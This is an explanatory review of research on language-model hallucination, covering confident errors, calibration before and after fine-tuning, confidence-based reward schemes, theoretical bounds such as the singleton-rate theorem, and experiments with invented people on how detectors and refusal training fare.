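
Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, went looking for errors that a certainty measure would miss. They used seven open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and two large sets of factual questions. They kept an error only if it passed three checks:

- The model could produce the right answer. It did so consistently when asked the plain question six times, once with the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness.
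- It gave a wrong answer to the same question after a short preamble. One preamble came from a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a test, contained deliberate spelling mistakes and recommended guessing over not answering.
- Its certainty in the wrong answer was above a threshold. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by first-token probability, by the gap to the runner-up and by semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

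Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers that passed the first two checks were above the threshold. This range doesn't prove much by itself, because some errors will be above any threshold unless the measure separates right from wrong perfectly. The overlap between the two preambles is better evidence, and it suggests that some questions are prone to confident errors whichever preamble comes before them. For Mistral on the trivia questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 28% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either preamble did so under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

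These errors aren't fabrications in the strict sense, since the model could give the right answer when asked plainly. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge. It puts the frequency of confident errors made despite having that knowledge at 9% to 43%. Confident fabrication falls in a different category, which the paper labels "uninformed guess", along with mistakes memorized from the training text.

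The sorting of errors was tested by altering the models' activations in a way that should help only if the right answer is stored in the model. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models had been able to recall and less than 8% of the errors on facts they hadn't. The distinction therefore seems real, but most errors remained in both groups. A probe trained specifically on confident errors about facts the model knew did only 1% to 5% better than general methods.

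*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rewords the question instead of repeating it. It defines a "semantic illusion" as an error that at least one equivalent wording corrects, and a "confabulation" as one where the model answers every wording wrongly without expressing uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently. In one of their examples, a model names the target of a cancer drug correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Under the 2026 definitions, that would probably be a semantic illusion if the wording made the difference. A model that gave a different wrong answer to each wording, without expressing uncertainty, would still meet the 2026 definition of confabulation.

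### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to make confident errors more common. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of Mistral's errors under the child's preamble had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the fine-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often answers with confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

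| Model | Expected calibration error | Wrong answers at 0.95 or more | Share of answers at 0.95 or more that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

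Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the fine-tuned models gave more high-confidence answers, both right and wrong. The deterioration is still large in the last column, which adjusts for this.

Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's), but their own numbers don't really support this. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors with plain prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it made 864 with the same plain prompts and 1,630 in the chat format. The weights alone therefore account for about half of the increase. The same calculation gives about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for a Llama model. The counts also vary between experiments, with Qwen3-8B making 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and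 924 in this one on the same number of questions.

When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that fine-tuned models had confidently answered wrong, the models kept giving the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models but 0.51 on fine-tuned ones, which is close to chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues got on models that had all been fine-tuned. The 2026 experiment used a lower sampling temperature, which makes answers vary less, and resampled only the confident errors. The 0.51 may therefore describe the hardest cases rather than fine-tuned models in general.

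### Estimates before and after a task

Chatbots don't automatically indicate how confident they are (UC Irvine, 2025), so a user who wants to know has to ask. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University paper, tested how accurate these confidence reports are. It compared people with four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini (originally Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Its five studies covered football results, the Academy Awards, guessing what a sketch was meant to show, and two sets of trivia questions whose answers nobody could look up online.

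Two of the researchers describe the procedure in *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast. Each participant usually saw a few practice items, estimated how many of the real items they would get right, and then did the task, rating their confidence after each item. At the end, without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

The clearest failure was Gemini's in the sketch task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that Gemini predicted it would identify an average of 10.03 of the 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.40. People also tended to be overconfident beforehand, but they usually moved their estimates closer to their actual scores afterwards. The chatbots generally didn't, and sometimes became more overconfident.

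Some results don't fit this pattern. Before the task, Sonnet was underconfident in both studies that included it, while the other three chatbots were always overconfident. On individual items, the chatbots were slightly better than people at giving higher confidence to the answers they got right, though neither group was good at it. Gemini's result is also an extreme case, because an estimate that hardly changes with performance will look worst on the task where performance is worst. The tasks involved predictions, pictures and private information, so they measure self-assessment more than fabrication. The chatbots were versions available to free users over a two-year period ending in 2025.

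### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leaves no reason to state low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

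If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. For p = 0.3, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This second property depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average even if the model states its confidence honestly, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the stated confidence is 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as an incentive to give wrong answers on purpose, which the Brier score avoids because it can never exceed 1.

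Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test where the model must combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
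|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for accurate confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The results in the middle row are what a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence on every question. Its calibration error would equal its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its AUROC would be 0.5. But the token probabilities of the same model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so they helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which its stated confidence did not.

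The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. A separate classifier trained to judge the model's answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but it requires running a second large model. In another experiment, training with the new reward on mathematics problems reduced the calibration error on such problems from 0.26 to 0.10. All the results come from a single model with seven billion parameters.

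Huang, Li and colleagues tried to correct token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Preference training, a common form of fine-tuning, widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. The standard method doesn't limit this gap, so they added a limit that depends on the model's entropy. With this limit, Mistral-7B made up to 850 (35.3%) fewer confident errors than with the standard method. It still made more than 1,500, compared with 97 for the pretrained model.

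Neither method teaches a model to abstain. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, and the expected reward p² is never lower than that, so no guess is too unlikely to be worth making. A model trained perfectly on this reward would still guess a stranger's birthday, but with a stated confidence of about 0.3%.

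## What theory proves about invention by a learner

Kalai and colleagues proved that models would invent details even after pretraining on error-free text. Their proof also indicates which details models will get wrong. The rate of false statements depends on how hard it is to tell them from true ones. The proof doesn't rely on next-word prediction or on the transformer architecture, so it covers any program that learns a probability distribution over text.

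### From judging texts to writing them

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). The training data contain only valid texts.

Kalai and colleagues then define a task called "is it valid?", in which a classifier must label each text as valid or not. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

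Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The tester labels a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of texts in the yes-or-no task that get the wrong label. Coin flipping gives 0.5, which doubles to 1.
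- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at each kind of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

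Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, which is 15% of the task. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also lie below the threshold. Valid texts can account for little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, again twice the misclassification rate.

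A stranger's birthday is a good test of the bound. Suppose the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so the dates above it have zero probability in both the model's output and the training data, and δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 0.9973.

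A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, since abstentions count as valid. Its classifier still rejects the right date, so the misclassification rate stays at 0.5. But if the training data always give the date, δ is now 1, because all the model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training data does. The bound drops below zero, so the theorem allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, but only if it is badly calibrated in this sense.

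Pretraining works against this kind of miscalibration because it minimises a loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the training texts. Suppose 60% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 50% of the training distribution does. Scaling down the probabilities above the threshold, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the loss's slope under this scaling. After pretraining, δ should therefore be close to zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A small δ doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

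### Facts that appear only once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how often the classifier fails. Kalai and colleagues work this out for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the others. The training data contain that answer in some cases and an abstention in others. Birthdays roughly fit this description.

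A learner can memorize the answers it has seen. For the others, Kalai and colleagues note in their supplement that nothing the learner does can depend on a birthday missing from its data, so they treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. Every date is then equally likely to be right, and whatever rule the classifier learned, it mislabels half of this part of the task on average. Doubling its overall misclassification rate gives an error rate about equal to the probability that a new example states a fact missing from the training data.

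Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear only once in her list. If she picked one of these 100 birds at random, there would be a 20% chance that none of the other 99 belonged to its species. The chance that the next bird she records belongs to a new species is therefore also about 20%.

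The singleton rate, sr, is the same fraction for facts. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation in the sample. The formula is the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 article.

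Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million training examples:

- 2/364 = 0.0055
- (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.0146
- 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.180

The model must therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong, minus δ. The sample must be large for this bound to be informative. The bound falls to 7.7% with one million examples and below zero with 10,000.

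This bound cannot be raised by much. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorizes every answer it sees, abstains at the rate found in the training data, and otherwise guesses uniformly. Its error rate in the birthday example is at most 0.201. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of the bound without questions or abstentions, and shown that it could not be improved by much either.

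According to the article's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the formula counts training examples, not people. Suppose 100 examples give the birthdays of eight celebrities ten times each and of 20 other people once each. The singleton rate is 0.20, although 20 of the 28 people (71%) appear only once. The error rate also assumes that people are asked about as often as they appear in the training data, where celebrities are common. A test with questions only about obscure people could produce a much higher rate.

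The theorem also explains invention better than it explains confidence. A calibrated model that spreads its probability over 365 dates would vary its answers, as the chatbot did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. The theorem doesn't account for an error that a model repeats every time.

Spurious associations can cause repeated errors, but the assumption that answers are uniformly random rules them out. (A separate theorem on kernel regression, a simpler learning method, covers correlated data.) If 90% of people with "-kov" surnames were born in Russia and the other 10% in Bulgaria, a calibrated model that knew only the surname and answered "Russia" 90% of the time would be wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). With no association between surname and country, it would be wrong half the time. The association makes errors rarer, but half of the remaining errors name Russia with a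 confidence of 0.9.

### Models that fit the task badly

Errors can also come from the model itself. Some families of models can't represent the right answer, however much data they get. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family could achieve, with any threshold. The theorem then becomes

error rate ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ.

If each question has exactly one valid reply out of C choices and abstaining isn't allowed, Kalai and colleagues can drop the correction terms:

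error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt.

Their example is the trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, say 0.7. It is then wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% on the second, or half the time on average. The average error is the same for any other probability. The formula also gives one half, because opt is 1/2 and C is 2.

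In the theory, the two-word limit is a hard inductive bias of the architecture, so no amount of text about people losing their minds would help.

Letter counting is a more modern example. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly, so an unhelpful representation can make a task hard without making it impossible.

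The trigram result is proven, while the letter-counting example is only an illustration. Kalai and colleagues don't calculate opt for any modern network, which would be hard to do. Opt also doesn't measure soft biases. If a network could represent the right solution but gradient descent leads it to a different one, opt may be zero while the model still makes many errors. The original theorem covers this case because it uses the trained model's misclassification rate, but it doesn't predict that rate.

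The singleton theorem doesn't explain invented references, the most familiar kind of fabrication, so a second cause is needed. Kalai and colleagues point out that books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, for example on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are well known for hallucinating references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor representation could be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they offer no proof or measurement for this.

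### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim, which applies to every language model, calibrated or not. They treat a model as a computable function that turns input text into output text. They represent the truth as another function, f, which gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

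Their proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models in some class, at every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
3. Define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on.

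Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question 5 also differs from the outputs of models 0 to 4, and likewise for every other question, then each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers the model would fail to match, and it constructs that set specifically to contradict the models. It doesn't show that a model will be wrong about birthdays or court cases, or how often it will be wrong about anything. Infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of what people ask. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would be wrong infinitely often, but few people would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues make this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and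 argue that this kind of inevitability can't explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

OpenAI replies that a model can decline to answer. A system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. By OpenAI's definition this system would never hallucinate, but by Xu and colleagues' definition it would hallucinate almost constantly, because "I don't know" is not the one correct output. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as a hallucination. If it has to be a false or unsupported statement, Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. The same reply works for problems that no program can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong code, because a model can still say that it doesn't have the answer.

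Das and Srivastava, in *Innovation* (2026), distinguish whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem covers both questions, but only for calibrated models. Such a model must hallucinate if the facts missing from its data have more than a negligible probability, and its hallucination rate is then roughly that probability. Xu and colleagues answer only the first question, for all models but with a much broader definition of hallucination.

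The calculator and database avoid hallucination, but they can't write a letter or summarize a meeting. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this trade-off. According to OpenAI's summary, they show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or suffer mode collapse, which means failing to produce the full range of valid output. A program that only recited sentences from an error-free training set would be an extreme case of mode collapse, since it would make no errors but also write nothing new. Abstaining is less drastic when the user has asked a factual question, because "I don't know" is a useful reply to a question about a stranger's birthday.

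### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the training data contain no errors is unrealistic, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because errors in real data only give the model more mistakes to copy.

The assumption of one correct answer matters more. The term |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, but it equals 1 for a true-or-false question, which makes the general bound useless. Many requests, such as "recommend a novel", have a large number of good answers. The arbitrary-facts theorem also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several ways, but they don't prove it.

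The theory is awkward to apply to longer texts. OpenAI suggests counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that is entirely made up. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such biographies would count as errors.

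Calibration is the most important assumption for chatbots, because later training can remove it. In a chart that OpenAI reprints, GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues say that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, since it should not hallucinate. In the birthday example, a δ of 0.18 is enough to reduce the bound to zero.

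When δ is large, the theorem no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate, but the model doesn't necessarily hallucinate less. A developer can make a model miscalibrated by training it to abstain more often than its training data do, which reduces hallucination, or by training it to put more probability on the guesses it already rates most likely, which may not. Huang, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning made token probabilities less calibrated and confident errors more common. They measured something different from δ, but their result shows that a model can lose calibration without fabricating less. The theorem therefore applies most directly to pretrained models, which few people use, and doesn't establish how much fabrication to expect from a chatbot.

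### Measuring the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version of the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

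This slope of one half is consistent with the bound. At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% requires miscalibration of about 50% or more, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They warn against treating the bound as an equation, because the slopes varied a lot with the type of model and the data.

Bigram models are also a slightly awkward test because they fit the task badly. A model that looks only at the previous item can easily join the cast of one film to the director of another. Data with few singletons also contain fewer distinct films, so the model has fewer such combinations to make. Some of the increase may therefore come from the poor fit or the variety of the data rather than from singletons themselves.

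Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on made-up biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also tested the calibration term by repeating some examples while keeping the singleton rate of the original data fixed. With the smaller T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

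In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while doing so early reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can lower the hallucination rate, as the theory allows, but how much it helps depends on the architecture and the timing. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the paper isn't an entirely independent check.

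Singletons may also have a benefit. The 2023 theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that true ones are extremely rare, which leaves a model almost no chance of saying something both new and correct. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces these assumptions with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If the frontier statements a model makes are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every hallucination among them. That is one discovery per hallucination when γ = 0.5 and one for every four hallucinations when γ = 0.2.

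They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a set of chemical elements as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. On unseen materials from the same database, a higher singleton rate led to more discoveries (correct new formulas) and more hallucinations. Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate when the number of distinct element sets was held constant, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. They don't report this check for hallucinations.

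With three or five passes through the training examples instead of one, calibration error rose with the singleton rate and the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. At high singleton rates, a single pass gave the most discoveries. Repetition, which reduced hallucination in the T5 models, may therefore also reduce the number of correct guesses a model makes about things it has never seen.

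## Training models on planted correlations

The singleton theorem does not cover facts that follow a pattern, such as birthplaces. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether such patterns make invented answers harder to detect. Researchers cannot adjust the strength of a pattern in real web text, so the team made up a population and trained models on it.

### Twenty thousand invented people

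Each of the 20,000 people has a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A program turns these into ordinary sentences, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ."

The researchers assigned attribute values to surnames and controlled the strength of the link with a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person's attribute takes the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the program picks it at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0 the surname is uninformative, and at ρ = 1 it determines the attribute.

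The pretraining text describes each of the first 10,000 people, the known ones, in 50 different wordings, and the models train on it four times. Fine-tuning then uses 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. Questions about the other 5,000 known people test whether a model can use facts that appeared only in pretraining. The remaining 10,000 people appear in neither stage.

This text contains no false statements and states every fact about a known person many times. Its singleton rate is therefore zero, and the theorem does not require any errors on questions about the people in it. The testers also ask about people the model has never seen, which makes invention possible.

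### Detectors and informative surnames

To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues changed the middle names of 2,000 known people to create people who did not exist in the training data. They asked small models built like GPT-2 for the birthplaces of both groups. The detectors then had to separate the answers about known people from the answers about invented ones.

Three of the five detectors use token probabilities: perplexity, next-token entropy, and the same entropy over a sliding window of tokens. The other two use the network's internal values. One is a linear probe, and the other is a score computed from the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to each other.

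Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all of them got worse as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most no longer separated the groups reliably. Wang and colleagues plot the AUROCs without a table of values, so the trend is clearer than the size of the drop. When ρ was high, the models tended to answer questions about people who weren't in the data with the value assigned to the person's surname, so they had evidently learned the planted link.

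They repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model already pretrained on ordinary text. They continued its pretraining on web pages mixed with the invented profiles, which another model had reworded to sound more natural. All the known people in this test had also appeared in the fine-tuning questions, which should have made them easier to recognize, but the detectors still failed at high ρ.

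In a further experiment, the researchers linked an attribute such as profession to the wording of a question instead of to names. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 when there was no link, but this dropped steeply as the link grew stronger. Most of the other detectors also got worse.

### A guess that is right nine times in ten

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces. The chance that a person comes from the place assigned to their surname is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901, because a random pick sometimes lands on that place. Each of the other 99 places has a probability of 0.001. First and middle names carry no information about birthplace, so a model can't improve on these odds for people who weren't in its training data. If it always gives the surname's place, it will be right for roughly 1,802 of 2,000 such people and wrong for 198.

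If the model also assigns that answer a probability of 0.901, it is perfectly calibrated but wrong about the exceptions, as in the earlier "-kov" example. Wang and colleagues don't compare the models' probabilities with ρ, so their results don't show whether the trained models were calibrated or gave their guesses a probability of, say, 0.99.

At ρ = 0.9, a calibrated model should be nearly certain about a person it remembers and 90.1% certain about one it doesn't, so a detector could still use the difference. At ρ = 0, the second figure is 1%. The correlation shrinks the gap, and noise can easily hide a small gap. Suppose the model's confidence in facts it remembers varies evenly between 0.85 and 1. At ρ = 0, and even at ρ = 0.8, every remembered fact gets more confidence than every guess, so the AUROC is 1. At ρ = 0.9, only 66% of the remembered facts get more than 0.901, and the AUROC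 drops to 0.66.

How bad this is depends on what counts as a hallucination. In the tests on invented people, Wang and colleagues count every answer about an unseen person as a hallucination. That is right if a hallucination is any unsupported claim, but not if the claim must also be false. For the 10,000 reserved people, most birthplace guesses based on surnames would be correct. Only the people with altered middle names have no birthplace, so any answer about them would be false.

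The choice of label changes the scores a lot. Suppose a detector that recognizes unseen people perfectly is tested on 2,000 known people, whose birthplaces the model gets right, and 2,000 reserved ones. Its AUROC is 1 under the paper's label. If only false answers count as positives, its AUROC falls to 0.76, because it gives the same score to the model's 1,802 correct guesses about reserved people as to the 198 wrong ones. Only about one in ten of the answers it flags would be false.

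It is reasonable to expect a detector to identify whether the model has any record of the person, since the full name is in principle enough to determine that. But the detector can't tell which guesses are false, because nothing available to the model distinguishes the 198 exceptions from the other 1,802. Finding them takes outside evidence, such as a birth record.

The surname guess has some value to a reader too. "Probably Camden, judging by the surname" would be honest and usually right. But "Camden" alone looks the same as a remembered fact, and a reader who takes it for one will be misled about where the answer came from, even when the city is correct.

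### Teaching the models to say "I don't know"

Refusal fine-tuning is meant to teach a model this difference between people it has a record of and people it doesn't. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, all answered "I don't know". They gave these people the same mix of names as the known ones, so that a model couldn't learn to refuse questions about people with certain surnames. They then asked the models about 5,000 known people and 5,000 other unknown people, and averaged the results over the six attributes. The models had about 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

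As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. The larger models did no better at high ρ, so the paper describes the problem as immune to scaling. That claim is strong given that the models spanned only a tenfold range of sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than most models people use.

The two declines together show that the models had become worse at telling known people from unknown ones, since they made more mistakes on both groups. If they had only become more willing to answer, they would have refused fewer questions about unknown people without losing accuracy on known ones, and if they had become more cautious, they would have refused more questions about both.

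The appendix shows that a mid-sized model almost never gave a wrong answer about a known person, even at high ρ. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" about people it had trained on. The facts may well still have been in the model, though the main text describes this as suppressed knowledge retrieval. If the model had been answering from surnames alone at ρ = 0.9, about 10% of its answers about known people would have been wrong. Since hardly any were, it was probably recalling the individuals whenever it answered.

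Refusal also didn't spread from one attribute to another. A model that learned to say "I don't know" about unseen people's birthplaces, for example, did not start saying it about their employers. Refusals made up a fixed 12% of the fine-tuning data, so covering more attributes left fewer refusals for each, and performance on the attributes already covered got worse. Using different unseen people for each attribute worked better than reusing the same ones.

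At ρ = 0.9, a model trained to maximise its score under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues should answer, even if an error loses nine points. A guess has a 0.901 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.901 − 9 × 0.099 = 0.01. The models in this experiment were instead trained on examples in which the answer for every unseen person was "I don't know", and they failed to learn that response. The experiment therefore shows that refusal training becomes less effective when surnames are informative, but not that the extra answers were mostly false. If the unknown people came from the same population, most of those answers were probably true.

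### Four larger models on SimpleQA

Nobody sets ρ in real training data, so Wang and colleagues needed a stand-in for their tests on commercial and open models. They used Wikipedia. For each SimpleQA question, they ran a model ten times and took its most common answer. They extracted the people, places, organizations and other entities from the question and the answer, and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

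J = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one.

If 250 articles mention at least one of two entities and 20 of these mention both, J is 0.08. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by J.

One of their examples asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The similarity between "computer scientist" and the association is 0.0785, about eight times the academy's 0.0099. Adve's name is also more similar to the association (0.0006) than to the academy (0.0002).

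The model may have followed the stronger link, but the example isn't a clear case of fabrication. Wang and colleagues think the correct fact was very probably in the model's pretraining data, in which case the model had the information and failed to retrieve it. In the surname experiments, by contrast, the models had no information about the unseen people.

The four models did not all get the same tests, and the meaning of "hallucination" changed between the invented people and SimpleQA.

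| Models | Detectors or measures | What counts as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style models, SmolLM2-1.7B | Perplexity, two kinds of entropy, attention score, linear probe | Any answer about a person absent from the training data |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B | The same five | An answer that doesn't match SimpleQA's |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 | Stated confidence from 1 to 5, self-consistency over ten answers | An answer that doesn't match SimpleQA's |

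GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 got only the two confidence measures because the researchers reached them through the companies' interfaces, which limited what they could measure.

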